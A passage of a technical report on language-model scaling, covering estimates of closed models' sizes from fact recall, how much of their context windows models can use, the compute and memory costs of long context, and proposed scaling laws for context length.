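Developers might therefore improve recall at a fixed size by repeating rare facts more often during training. Li's flat trend suggests they have not done this for the facts he tested, but it does not prove that they couldn't. Longer reasoning seems less promising because it raised scores by an average of 2.3 points across 30 pairs of models and made no difference on the hardest questions. It probably helps a model retrieve facts it has already stored.

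A newer model can recall fewer facts than its predecessor. GPT-4 answered 68.6 percent of the questions correctly and GPT-4o 65.4 percent, although GPT-4o had a slightly lower pretraining loss on code. On Li's scale, this drop corresponds to about 37 percent fewer parameters, but Erdil estimated a reduction of almost 90 percent. Either GPT-4o was larger than he thought, or OpenAI had found a way to store more facts per parameter.

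### Estimating the size of closed models from what they know

If recall depends on size, a closed model's recall score should roughly indicate its size. The first version of Li's paper estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters, Claude Opus 4.6 had 5.3 trillion and OpenAI's o1 had 3.5 trillion. Benjamin and Lawrence reran his code and found two serious problems.

One problem was in the scoring. Li subtracted a point for each wrong answer, and small models guess wrong so often that their scores on the harder levels should have been negative. His software raised those scores to zero, although the paper said it did not. This made small models look better than they were, so each tenfold increase in size appeared to raise scores less. As a result, a closed model that scored a few points above the largest open ones appeared to be many times their size.

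The other problem was the questions, 131 of which Benjamin and Lawrence flagged as ambiguous or wrong. For one about which country Cape Simpson is in, the only accepted answer was Greenland, but there are also Cape Simpsons in Alaska and Antarctica. About a quarter of the questions about researchers used a name that several researchers share.

With both problems corrected, their estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to 1.5 trillion parameters. They do not claim that this is the true size. They consider a method that can give either 9.7 trillion or 1.5 trillion, depending on such choices, too unreliable for estimating the size of frontier models.

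Li accepted much of the criticism. In his revised paper, he removes the penalty for wrong answers, drops 89 questions, and estimates that GPT-5.5 has about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90 percent range of 1.5 trillion to 15.1 trillion. That range may be too narrow for the largest models, since he had only two calibration points above 1 trillion.

The sizes that Musk has disclosed allow a check:

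| Model | Li's revised estimate | Disclosed size |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 2.1 trillion | 3 trillion |
| Grok 4 | 2.0 trillion | 3 trillion |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.69 trillion | 0.5 trillion |

All three are within a factor of 1.5, which is encouraging, but they come from one company. The method works less well for models that often decline to answer, because it counts a refusal as not knowing the answer. Li's estimates fall from about 890 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 240 billion for Opus 4.8. He attributes the drop to Opus 4.8 refusing more often, and treats such figures as lower bounds.

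### Ceilings that moved and ceilings that did not

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) made the comparison that Hooker's plot lacks. They collected scores for about 7,000 open models on six benchmarks. For each level of pretraining compute, they estimated a score ceiling that only 2 percent of models should exceed. They fitted the ceilings to models from one period and checked how many models from the next period exceeded them.

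Between mid-2024 and March 2025, the ceilings hardly moved on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), the science test GPQA, and two reasoning tests, BBH and MUSR. On these four benchmarks, the share of new models above the old ceiling stayed within 2 percentage points of the expected share. The ceiling kept rising on the hardest problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions.

These ceilings apply to a given amount of compute, and a small model can use a lot of compute if its developer trains it for long enough. A second analysis therefore estimated the ceiling for models with 13 billion parameters at the beginning and end of the data:

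| Benchmark | Earliest ceiling | Latest ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 3% | 94% |
| MMLU-Pro | 15% | 52% |

Hooker's pattern is real but depends on the task. Small models nearly matched the top scores in mathematics, while larger ones kept a clear lead on MMLU-Pro. According to the fitted formula, a tenfold increase in parameters would raise the latest mathematics ceiling from 94 percent to between 97 and 99 percent, and the latest MMLU-Pro ceiling from 52 percent to between 63 and 76 percent. The exact figures depend on which logarithm the formula uses.

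Size did not strictly fix even the MMLU-Pro ceiling, which more than tripled for 13-billion-parameter models. Longer training is a likely reason, and would fit with the stable ceilings at equal compute. If so, the small models in these comparisons may still have taken a lot of compute to train, since training a 13-billion-parameter model on about 13 trillion tokens takes 10^24 operations.

The mathematics result has two weaknesses. A model that already scores 94 percent has little room to improve, so larger models may have an advantage on harder problems that doesn't appear in these scores. Some models may also have trained on the test questions. Zhang and colleagues found no clear sign that models released after the AIME 2025 competition did unusually well on its problems, but their comparison was with scores on MATH-500, whose older problems all the models could have seen.

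### Which abilities still depend on size

Li also calculated how fast scores on other benchmarks rose among open models of equal size:

| Test | Gain per month at equal size | Models |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 1.99 points | 30 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.82 points | 25 |
| MMLU | 0.58 points | 30 |
| Li's factual questions | 0.09 points | 93 |
| SimpleQA | 0.03 points | 10 |

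Models of the same size improved faster on tests that depend more on reasoning. At these rates, a model of fixed size would gain about 24 points a year on GPQA Diamond and about one point on Li's questions. The GPQA result does not necessarily conflict with the stable ceiling that Zhang and colleagues found, because they held compute fixed, while Li held only size fixed, used developers' self-reported scores, and included data from 2026.

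Zhang and colleagues provide separate evidence by comparing base models with models refined after pretraining. Base models already scored close to the highest scores refined models reach on MMLU-Pro, but far below them on mathematics and on IFEval, a test of following instructions. Refinement therefore added a lot of skill but little knowledge.

Recall of obscure facts depends most clearly on size, and total parameters matter more for it than active ones. Broad exam-style knowledge also depends on size, but longer training can make up part of the difference. Better data, refinement and longer training can provide mathematical ability, instruction following and much scientific reasoning without a larger model, at least at the level these benchmarks test. It is still unclear whether they can do the same for harder work. To find out, a developer would have to train models of several sizes with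 the same data and methods, and test them on problems that even the largest often fails.

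## How much of the context window models can use

A model may need to be large to recall obscure facts, but users can also put those facts in its input. If models made full use of long inputs, context could replace some of the parameters that now store knowledge. AI Central's *The million token models* lists context windows of 1 million tokens for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen 3.6 Plus in early 2026, and 10 million for Meta's Llama 4 Scout.

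The best models can answer questions about a document of 256,000 tokens almost as well as about a short one. They do much worse at similar lengths when they have to work through many items, tell near-identical passages apart or complete a task in many steps.

### How testers measure effective context length

In 2023 testers began hiding one sentence in a long stretch of unrelated text and asking models to find it, a test known as "needle in a haystack". A model can often pass by finding where the question's words reappear and ignoring everything else. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH* (Jain and Velingker, 2026) describes how later benchmarks made this harder. RULER (2024) works at any input length and adds tasks, such as counting frequent words, that require the model to look at the whole text. NoLiMa (2025) also uses a hidden sentence, but one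 that shares almost no words with the question. For example, the question might ask which character has been to France when the text says only that one character lives beside the Eiffel Tower.

Effective context length depends on the task and the score that counts as a pass. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for GPT-4o, which has a 128,000-token context window, on two RULER tasks that involve answering questions from a collection of documents.

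| Input length (tokens) | First task | Second task | Second task, copying out the evidence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 90.4% | 71.2% | 73.2% |
| 8,000 | 87.2% | 71.4% | 74.0% |
| 16,000 | 88.8% | 69.4% | 72.8% |
| 32,000 | 87.8% | 68.4% | 72.4% |
| 64,000 | 87.8% | 67.0% | 70.6% |
| 128,000 | 88.2% | 63.2% | 65.4% |

On the first task, GPT-4o's effective context length is the full 128,000 tokens if the pass mark is 85 percent, but only 4,000 if it is 90 percent. On the second task, the model never reaches 85 percent, and its effective length is 64,000 tokens at a pass mark of 65 percent and 8,000 at 70 percent.

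For the last column, the researchers had GPT-4o copy out the relevant passages and then answer from the copy alone. This raised its scores by only 2 to 4 points, but at a pass mark of 70 percent it lengthened the effective context from 8,000 tokens to 64,000. When accuracy falls slowly with length, a small gain in accuracy can keep a model above the pass mark at much greater lengths.

### Length hurts even when the model finds everything

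A common explanation for falling scores is that models fail to find the relevant text. Du and colleagues tested this by putting all the information needed for a problem in one block at the start of the input, where it was very easy to find, and the question at the end, with essays in between. The problems came from GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU and HumanEval (short programming exercises). A fourth task asked for the sum of three variables from a list of 50. In separate runs, they asked the models to recite each problem exactly.

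Llama 3.1 8B could recite 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems without error in inputs of 30,000 tokens, about as many as in short inputs. But it answered far fewer of the problems correctly in the long inputs than in the short ones.

The essays might have distracted the model, so the researchers replaced them with blank spaces, and accuracy still fell. They then blocked attention to the filler altogether. The model now worked from exactly the same text as in the short version, with nothing changed except the distance between the problem and the question:

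| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, no gap | Llama 3.1 8B, gap of 30,000 tokens | Mistral 7B, no gap | Mistral 7B, gap of 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of three variables | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| GSM8K | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| MMLU | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| HumanEval | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

The distance between the problem and the question does not fully explain the drop either. When the researchers put the problem directly before the question and up to 30,000 spaces in front of both, accuracy still fell by as much as 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral. They suspect that the way models learn positions during training is part of the cause.

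This is convincing evidence that length alone can hurt small open models, but the evidence for larger ones is much weaker. With 30,000 spaces between the problem and the question, GPT-4o lost 7 points on GSM8K, 3 on HumanEval, 1 on MMLU and none on the sums. Gemini 2.0 lost no more than 4 points on any task and gained 6 on GSM8K. The researchers could not block attention inside these closed models, and they did not check whether the models could recite the problems. All the models are now old, and 30,000 tokens is a small part of a current context window.

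Copying out the evidence also raised Mistral's GSM8K score from 35.5 to 66.7 percent when the input included about 26,000 tokens of essays. Users of weaker models may therefore get better answers by giving them less text, even when all of it would fit in the context window.

### Reading real documents

*LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 models on 1,500 questions about real English and Chinese documents of 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. AI models drafted the questions and answers, and human experts corrected them. The tasks include ranking passages, summarizing, tracing changes between versions of a program and finding contradictions.

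Document length hardly affected the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 74.5 on the shortest documents and 71.8 on the longest. The kind of question mattered more. Leading models scored 7 to 11 points lower on questions that required combining evidence from the whole document than on questions that needed only one part.

The benchmark also shows that a large window does not make a model good at using it. MiniMax-Text-01 accepts 4 million tokens but scored only 45.0. When models could reason before answering, it scored lower than 9 of the 25 models with windows of 128,000 tokens. It scored lower than 4 of the 20 that also answered directly. These results do not support Chen and colleagues' statement that it fell behind most of those models. The comparison also did not test the rest of its window, since no document was longer than about 256,000 tokens.

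Their main conclusion is that training for long context helps more than adding parameters. They base it on Alibaba's Qwen3 models:

| Model | Context window | Score with reasoning | Score when answering directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 128,000 | 40.8 | 31.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 128,000 | 44.3 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | 128,000 | 47.1 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 128,000 | 51.1 | 40.3 |
| Qwen3 4B, later release | 256,000 | 45.7 | 36.8 |

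The later 4-billion-parameter model beat the original 8-billion one but not the 14-billion one. The new release therefore improved performance as much as multiplying the parameter count by between two and three and a half, which is a substantial gain. Qwen3 32B still scored higher, so the results do not show that size has stopped mattering for long inputs.

They also cannot show that long-context training caused the gain, because a later release may differ in many other ways. The test favored the newer model in two ways. Chen and colleagues cut the middle out of documents that exceeded a model's window, and they let models with larger windows write four times as much while reasoning. The newer model also led when both had to answer directly, so the extra room for reasoning does not explain the result.

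### From 128,000 to 1 million tokens

LongBench Pro tests only up to a quarter of the context window that leading models now offer. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models at eight lengths from 8,000 to 1 million tokens. It combined nine tests, including retrieval, reasoning, question answering, programming and memory for long conversations. It left out RULER's aggregation tasks because they had become so easy that they no longer separated the best models.

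Each model gets one score for inputs up to 128,000 tokens and another for inputs up to 1 million. Inputs longer than 512,000 tokens account for about half the weight in the length-dependent part of the second score.

| Model | Score up to 128,000 tokens | Rank | Score up to 1 million tokens | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8 | 1 | 68.5 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.1 | 2 | 70.5 | 1 |
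| GPT-5.5 | 74.6 | 3 | 67.8 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.7 | 4 | 58.2 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 71.6 | 8 | 59.1 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.9 | 10 | 51.8 | 11 |

Twenty of the 26 models changed rank between the two scores, seven of them by two places or more. Some of these changes reflect the size of a model's window rather than how well the model uses it. GPT-5.2 accepts 400,000 tokens, so Huang and colleagues had to cut the middle out of the longest inputs to make them fit. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 accept 1 million tokens, so their losses of 9 and 7 points are better evidence of how performance declines inside a window. Even these losses understate the decline, because one of the three parts of the score comes from fixed-length tests and is the same in both columns.

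The decline differed greatly between tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro's retrieval score fell from 85 to 50 when the longer inputs were included, but it still scored 98 on a test of classifying new items from labelled examples. GPT-5.2 also scored 98 on the classification test, even though it was missing the middle of the longest inputs. A likely reason is that many examples are redundant, so a model can miss some without much effect on its score, whereas overlooking one passage in retrieval can make the answer wrong.

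### Agents and exhaustive searches

An agent has to decide what to read, and its context fills up as it works. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tested seven models on 15 office and data tasks, such as collecting exam dates from a course website and emails into a spreadsheet. The instructions stayed the same while the number of courses, messages and other records grew. The paper measured the size of these records as the number of tokens an agent would have to read to see everything relevant.

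| Size of surroundings (tokens) | Claude Opus 4.5 (window 200,000) | GPT-5.2 (window 400,000) | Gemini 3 Flash (window 1.05 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 96.0% | 72.0% | 64.0% |
| 32,000 | 84.0% | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| 64,000 | 65.3% | 52.0% | 36.0% |
| 128,000 | 34.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| 256,000 | 14.7% | 21.3% | 17.3% |

With a pass mark of 80 percent, Claude Opus 4.5 could handle up to 32,000 tokens of surrounding context, about a sixth of its window. Its score at 256,000 tokens is partly due to that length exceeding its window. Gemini 3 Flash's window was about four times as large as the longest context required, but its success rate also fell by almost three-quarters.

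However, larger surroundings contain more records to process as well as being longer, and one mistake can spoil the whole task. An agent that handles each record correctly 99 percent of the time would complete 90 percent of tasks with ten records but only 37 percent of tasks with a hundred. Zeng and colleagues also found that the amount agents read stopped increasing once the surroundings exceeded about 96,000 tokens, so they missed information that would have fitted in their context windows. Techniques such as deleting old tool results or letting the agent process data with a program improved success rates substantially.

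PredicateLongBench, a benchmark by Jain and Velingker, shows how much difficulty can vary between inputs of the same length. In its main task, a model has to search a list of about 26,000 random words, or 128,000 tokens, for the only five consecutive words in alphabetical order. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 97 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 62 percent. The researchers then scattered eight decoys through the list, each a run of five words with two neighbors in the wrong order. Opus fell to 1 percent and GPT-5.4 to zero. When the researchers placed the same decoys close to the correct answer, the two models scored 98 and 70 percent.

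The scattered decoys lowered scores much less when the lists were made from real documents. Opus fell from 61 to 49 percent, and GPT-5.4 stayed at 36 percent. The collapse on random words therefore poorly predicts how models handle ordinary text.

Most failures occurred because models reached the limit of 16,000 output tokens before they finished searching. With a limit of 128,000, GPT-5.4 solved 92 percent of the basic problems. It solved only 10 percent when the researchers used shorter words, which let them fit 60,000 words into the same number of tokens. The benchmark therefore measures how much searching a model can do as well as how much text it can use. A short program would solve every version, so an agent that can run code might not need to read the list.

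Short inputs can also be too hard for most models. CL-bench (Dou, Zhang et al., 2026) tests whether models can apply new information they are given, such as the laws of an invented country or the manual for an unfamiliar product. The inputs average only 10,400 tokens, but ten leading models solved an average of 17.2 percent of the tasks, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 percent.

Strict grading explains part of this, because an answer must meet all of about 17 criteria. A model with an independent 92 percent chance of meeting each one would pass only about a quarter of the time. Dou and colleagues also report that scores fall as inputs get longer, but their longest group contains inputs of over 120,000 tokens, although they give the maximum as 65,000. CL-bench is therefore better evidence that models struggle to learn from context than that longer inputs cause the difficulty.

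### Does usable context grow slowly?

Epoch AI found in 2025 that the usable part of the context window was growing faster than the window itself. Among the models with the longest windows at the time of their release, window size had grown about 30-fold a year since mid-2023. The input length at which the top models reached 80 percent accuracy on two benchmarks had risen more than 250-fold in nine months. These results contradict a common objection to relying on longer context, which is that developers keep enlarging the window while the usable part barely grows.

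One of the benchmarks, Fiction.liveBench, tests understanding of stories. The other, MRCR, tests whether a model can reproduce a particular passage from a long conversation that contains similar ones. For each model and benchmark, Epoch AI fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of input length and found the input length at which the line crossed 80 percent. It then averaged each model's two results.

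| Model | Released | Context window | Length at 80 percent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | September 2024 | 2 million | 6,900 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 200,000 | 19,600 |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 10 million | 460 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 1 million | 2,400 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 200,000 | 126,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 1 million | 877,000 |

The usable length of Google's leading model thus grew more than a hundredfold while its context window halved. Llama 4 Scout had by far the largest window but one of the shortest usable lengths.

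The direction of the trend is more certain than its speed. Epoch AI estimates that usable length was growing 3,000-fold a year, with a plausible range of 200-fold to 20,000-fold. Its figures for two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, both labelled March 2025, differ ninefold. The June version's figure of 877,000 tokens is partly extrapolated, because Fiction.liveBench only tested up to 192,000.

The method also turns moderate gains in accuracy into large gains in usable length. If accuracy falls by 10 points for every tenfold increase in length, a model that improves by 24 points at all lengths will have 250 times the usable length. Much of the growth may therefore come from models getting better at these tasks even on short inputs.

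The result also depends heavily on the task. Epoch AI used the easiest version of MRCR, which has two similar passages. On the version with eight, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 80 percent only at 8,000 tokens.

ATLAS includes that harder version, which allows a rough update. GPT-5.2 averaged 88 percent on it between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, so unless its accuracy rose with length, it must have scored above 80 percent at 64,000 tokens. Usable length on this test therefore grew at least eightfold in less than a year, although the two sources may have graded answers differently.

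Context windows have almost stopped growing. Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted 2 million tokens in May 2024, twice as many as most leading models accepted in early 2026. If the longest windows had grown 30-fold a year after May 2024, they would have reached about 1.8 billion tokens by May 2026.

The size of a context window is also partly a commercial decision. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI releases, notes that Anthropic said in March 2024 that its Claude 3 models could accept more than 1 million tokens, but offered customers 200,000. Claude Sonnet 4 got a 1-million-token window the following year. In March 2026, Google still charged more for inputs above 200,000 tokens, and OpenAI for inputs above 272,000.

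The table compares successive models from the same developer by their average scores on ATLAS's three basic tests, which cover retrieval, combining scattered facts, and reasoning. The last column is calculated from the two averages that Huang and colleagues published.

| Model | 8,000 to 128,000 tokens | 128,000 to 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89 | 76 |
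| Gemini 3 Pro | 80 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86 | 64 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88 | 55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86 | 63 |
| GPT-5.5 | 89 | 77 |

Larger windows explain only some of these gains. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 20 points higher than Opus 4.5 at lengths both models accept. GPT-5.4 already accepted 1 million tokens, but GPT-5.5 scored 14 points higher on the longest inputs.

The claim of slow growth is therefore wrong for finding passages, following a story and combining facts from a long text. It fits practical work better, though not in every case. On the ATLAS tests of question answering, programming, memory and learning from examples, GPT-5.5 scored 56.3 over the full range of lengths, barely above GPT-5.4's 55.4, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 66.4, up from Gemini 3 Pro's 60.0.

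Usable context for agents and exhaustive searches was short in early 2026. LOCA-bench and PredicateLongBench each measured it at only one point in time, so they can't show how fast it is growing. CL-bench allows one comparison between versions, and GPT-5.2 solved fewer tasks (18.1 percent) than the older GPT-5.1 (23.7 percent). None of these benchmarks covers Claude Fable 5, GPT-6 or their successors, so these weaknesses may have shrunk since.

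## Why long context is costly, and proposed scaling laws for it

Ordinary attention compares each token with all earlier ones, so doubling the length of an input roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. It also doubles the size of the key-value cache. Laboratories can supply the extra compute and memory up to a point, but the published scaling laws for context length suggest that each doubling lowers loss by less than the one before.

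### What attention and the cache cost

Llama 2 70B has 80 layers and represents each token with 8,192 numbers in each layer. Applying its 70 billion parameters takes about 1.4 × 10^11 operations per token, however long the input is. Attention adds work for every earlier token. In each layer, comparing a query with one earlier key takes 2 × 8,192 operations, and adding that token's value to the weighted average takes the same number. Over 80 layers, this adds up to about 2.6 million operations for each pair of tokens. An input of n tokens has about n²/2 pairs.

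Each key and each value that a layer adds to the cache consists of 8 "heads", or parallel parts, of 128 numbers. At 2 bytes per number, one token takes up

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes

or about 0.33 megabytes.

| Input length (tokens) | Operations for parameters | Operations for attention | Cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.4 × 10^15 | 1.3 × 10^14 | 3.3 gigabytes |
| 100,000 | 1.4 × 10^16 | 1.3 × 10^16 | 33 gigabytes |
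| 1 million | 1.4 × 10^17 | 1.3 × 10^18 | 330 gigabytes |

Attention adds only about 9 percent to the computation needed to read a 10,000-token input, but at 1 million tokens it takes more than nine times as much computation as the parameters do.

Memory is often the tighter limit. A million-token cache is more than twice the size of the model, which is 140 gigabytes at 2 bytes per parameter. A GB300 rack with 10 terabytes free for caches could serve about 3,000 users with 10,000-token inputs, but only about 30 with million-token inputs. The chips also have to read a user's whole cache to generate each new token. They can read the parameters once for many users, but they have to read each user's cache separately, so serving more people at once does not reduce the amount of cache read per user.

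In *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models* (2023), Xiong, Liu and colleagues at Meta extended Llama 2 to longer inputs. They calculated that attention becomes the main computational load of the 70-billion-parameter model above 49,152 tokens. Their calculation compares each token with the whole sequence, including later tokens that the model cannot use. Software that skips those later tokens doubles the threshold to about 98,000, in line with the table.

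Developers can avoid much of this extra compute in pretraining by using short sequences first. Xiong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 4,096-token sequences for 80 percent of its training and on 32,768-token sequences for the rest. This took 40 percent less compute than using long sequences throughout, and perplexity was slightly better. Scores on three of four long-document tests were about the same, but the score on the fourth was 25.0 instead of 28.6.

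### Why models use long inputs poorly

The best-supported cause is that models handle unfamiliar positions badly. Many models encode position with RoPE, which rotates each token's query and key by angles that depend on the token's position. How well two tokens match then depends partly on the distance between them, and distances longer than any in training produce combinations of angles that the model has not learned to handle.

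Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, tested Llama 2 7B, whose original window is about 4,000 tokens, on RULER. It scored 82 percent at 4,000 tokens and zero at 8,000. After brief training on 8,000-token sequences with YaRN, it scored 59 percent at 8,000. Extended models were still weak near the end of their new windows. At 64,000 tokens, a version extended to that length scored about 23 percent, while one extended to 128,000 scored 38 percent.

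Training on long sequences is not enough if the position method suppresses distant tokens. Xiong and colleagues found that Llama 2 with RoPE's original settings could not use text more than 4,000 to 6,000 tokens away, even after extensive training on longer sequences. After they slowed RoPE's rotation by raising one constant from 10,000 to 500,000, the 7-billion-parameter model could retrieve the first sentence of a 32,768-token input.

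Irrelevant text is another cause, because distracting tokens can take attention away from useful ones. Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models*, gave GPT-4.1 extracts of up to 256 tokens that contained the answer to a question, then added unrelated passages until the input reached 2,048 tokens. Accuracy fell from 63.5 to 57.0 percent on SQuAD, where the answer lies in a single passage, and from 57.5 to 30.5 percent on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents.

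Dhara and Sheth suggest a simple formula in which useful text receives attention in proportion to its share of the tokens, and each further step of reasoning multiplies the loss. Here the useful share fell to an eighth, so the formula implies an eightfold drop in success for one step and a 64-fold drop for two. The actual drops were far smaller, so attention does not spread evenly over the input. Guessing may also have contributed to the HotpotQA result, because a 256-token extract can leave out some of the evidence, and extra passages add more wrong names to choose from.

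Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs*, found that extra text can reduce accuracy even when it contains useful information. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions about a 16,000-token collection of passages but let it read only the last part. Accuracy rose as they lengthened this extract to about 6,000 tokens and then fell, although longer extracts contained the answers to more of the questions. Distraction cannot fully explain such declines, because Du and colleagues found that accuracy fell with distance even when they blocked attention to the filler.

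Evidence is mixed for the third proposed cause, a shortage of long documents whose distant parts depend on each other. Xiong and colleagues removed most of the long texts from Llama 2's training mix before extending a 7-billion-parameter model. This model did better on three of four long-document tests than one extended with the full mix, and giving long texts more weight brought no consistent benefit. But the tests used inputs of at most 16,384 tokens, and the researchers selected texts by length, not by whether their distant parts were related.

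More training on long sequences helps. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, trained a 1.22-billion-parameter model on about 100 billion tokens in 32,000-token sequences after ordinary pretraining. Its RULER scores were still improving at the end. The gains remained after the context was extended to 128,000 tokens and after later fine-tuning, so some models may use long inputs poorly because their developers ended this stage too soon.

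### Loss as a function of context length

Xiong and colleagues proposed the simplest law for context length:

L(c) = (α / c)^β + γ

Here c is the number of tokens of context, γ is the loss that would remain with unlimited context, and α and β are constants. The law was fitted separately for each model size, using contexts of up to 32,768 tokens. For the 70-billion-parameter model, β is about 0.51, so each doubling of context reduces the loss above γ to about 70 percent of its previous value. Halving that part of the loss takes almost four times the context.

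Under the refitted Chinchilla law, doubling a model's parameters removes about 21 percent of the loss caused by its limited size. Context has a larger exponent, so doubling it removes a larger share of the loss caused by limited context, but the absolute gain also depends on how large that loss is. For a model with 70 billion parameters, limited size adds about 0.081 to the loss, and doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 0.017. Doubling the context lowers it by more than that only if limited context contributes more than about 0.058 to the loss.

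Suppose it accounts for 0.100 (an invented figure) at 4,096 tokens. The table shows three doublings. The last column gives the extra computation for the final input token, using the costs calculated above.

| Context (tokens) | Loss from limited context | Fall from this doubling | Extra compute per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.100 | | |
| 8,192 | 0.070 | 0.030 | 7% |
| 16,384 | 0.049 | 0.021 | 13% |
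| 32,768 | 0.034 | 0.015 | 23% |

Doubling the parameters would roughly double the compute per token. In this example, the first two doublings of context lower the loss more than doubling the parameters would, and all three add much less compute. If the law held for contexts of up to about 1 million tokens, the last doubling would lower the loss by only 0.0025 and raise the compute per token by about 90 percent. Doubling the parameters would then lower the loss seven times as much for a similar increase in compute.

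That last comparison extrapolates far beyond the data, since Xiong and colleagues trained the 70-billion-parameter model on sequences of only 16,384 tokens. The example also combines two laws fitted to different texts and tokenizers, so only the pattern is informative.

Average loss also understates how much long context helps some users. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on text hundreds of pages earlier, and having that text in context lowers the token's loss by 3. The average loss falls by only 0.003, but that token may be the name or number the user asked for.

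### Why a longer window can make a model worse

In the law above, more context always helps. Shi and colleagues explain why it sometimes does not by dividing loss into two parts:

L(l, D) = C₀ + C / l^γ + A(l) / D^α(l)

In this formula, l is the context length and D is the number of training tokens. The first two terms give the loss of an ideal predictor that uses l tokens of context, and this loss falls as l grows. The last term is the difference in loss between the trained model and the ideal predictor. Longer texts can differ from one another in more ways, so a fixed number of training examples covers the possibilities more thinly. The exponent α therefore falls as l grows, and the gap becomes harder to close with more data.

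The best context length is where the two effects balance. If doubling the length lowers the ideal loss by 0.03 but widens the gap by 0.05, the model's loss rises by 0.02. With enough extra data to limit the widening to 0.01, the same doubling lowers the model's loss by 0.02.

Shi and colleagues tested this by training small GPT-2 models on 200 to 750 million tokens. Each dataset size had a best context length, which grew with the amount of data. The result supports the theory for datasets so small that the models had started to overfit them. It does not establish the best length for a model trained on trillions of tokens, which could be far longer than current context windows.

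Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, found a similar pattern with more data. They trained models of 20 million to 750 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of long books, varying only the training window, from 512 to 32,768 tokens. The best window was about 8,192 tokens for predicting text and about 2,048 for tests of language understanding and knowledge. When they kept sequence length the same but removed the long-range context, both the gain up to the best window and the decline beyond it disappeared.

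Their explanation is that a model has less need to store information in its parameters if it can find that information in its context. They tested this by fine-tuning Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters on questions accompanied by eight documents. Models trained with more relevant documents did better when the test included helpful ones, but worse when it included none or misleading ones.

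Xiong and colleagues measured how one model's loss falls as it reads more, while Uzunoglu and colleagues compared models trained with different context windows, testing them mostly on short inputs. These results therefore do not contradict Xiong and colleagues' law. The two groups disagree about whether long-context training harms performance on short inputs. Llama 2 70B's MMLU score rose from 68.9 to 71.7 after long-context training, but that training added 400 billion tokens, including new data, which could have hidden any harm from the longer window.

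### How much a model has to remember

In *L²M*, Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025) studied how much a model must store to make full use of a long text. They split a text of L tokens in half and considered the mutual information between the halves, which is how much knowing the first half reduces uncertainty about the second. Using Llama 3.1 405B to estimate probabilities in old books and Wikipedia, they found that the mutual information grows as a power of length, L^β, over thousands of tokens.

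A model that has finished the first half can use it only through what it has stored. The information it can carry forward therefore cannot exceed the capacity of that store:

information carried forward ≤ constant × size of stored state + log(vocabulary size)

The last term accounts for the current token. If the shared information grows as L^β, the stored state must grow at least as fast, or the model will eventually miss some of the connections between the halves.

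Ordinary attention meets this condition because its cache grows in proportion to length and β is at most 1. Models that compress the past into a fixed-size state, such as Mamba, do not meet it unless developers make them larger as texts get longer. In a test on books with 4,096-token sequences, a GPT-2 model with 355 million parameters performed worse than a Mamba model with 790 million at early positions but caught up at later ones.

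The value of β is uncertain. Chen and colleagues cite earlier estimates from about 0.5 to 0.95, which imply that a text ten times as long would require a state between 3 and 9 times as large. The condition also doesn't specify the length at which a particular fixed state becomes too small, and it doesn't guarantee good predictions, because a model can store everything and still fail to use it.

The cache is far larger than this argument requires. In the 70-billion-parameter example, it uses 2.6 million bits per token, but 18 bits are enough to identify a token in a 200,000-entry vocabulary. Most of the cache saves the model from repeating calculations, so designers may be able to shrink it greatly without losing information about the text.

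### Laws that combine context with size or compute

Montgomery and colleagues fitted test scores to both training compute C and input length n:

score = [1 − exp(−A(C / C₀)^a)] × [1 − exp(−B(n / n₀)^b)] × penalty

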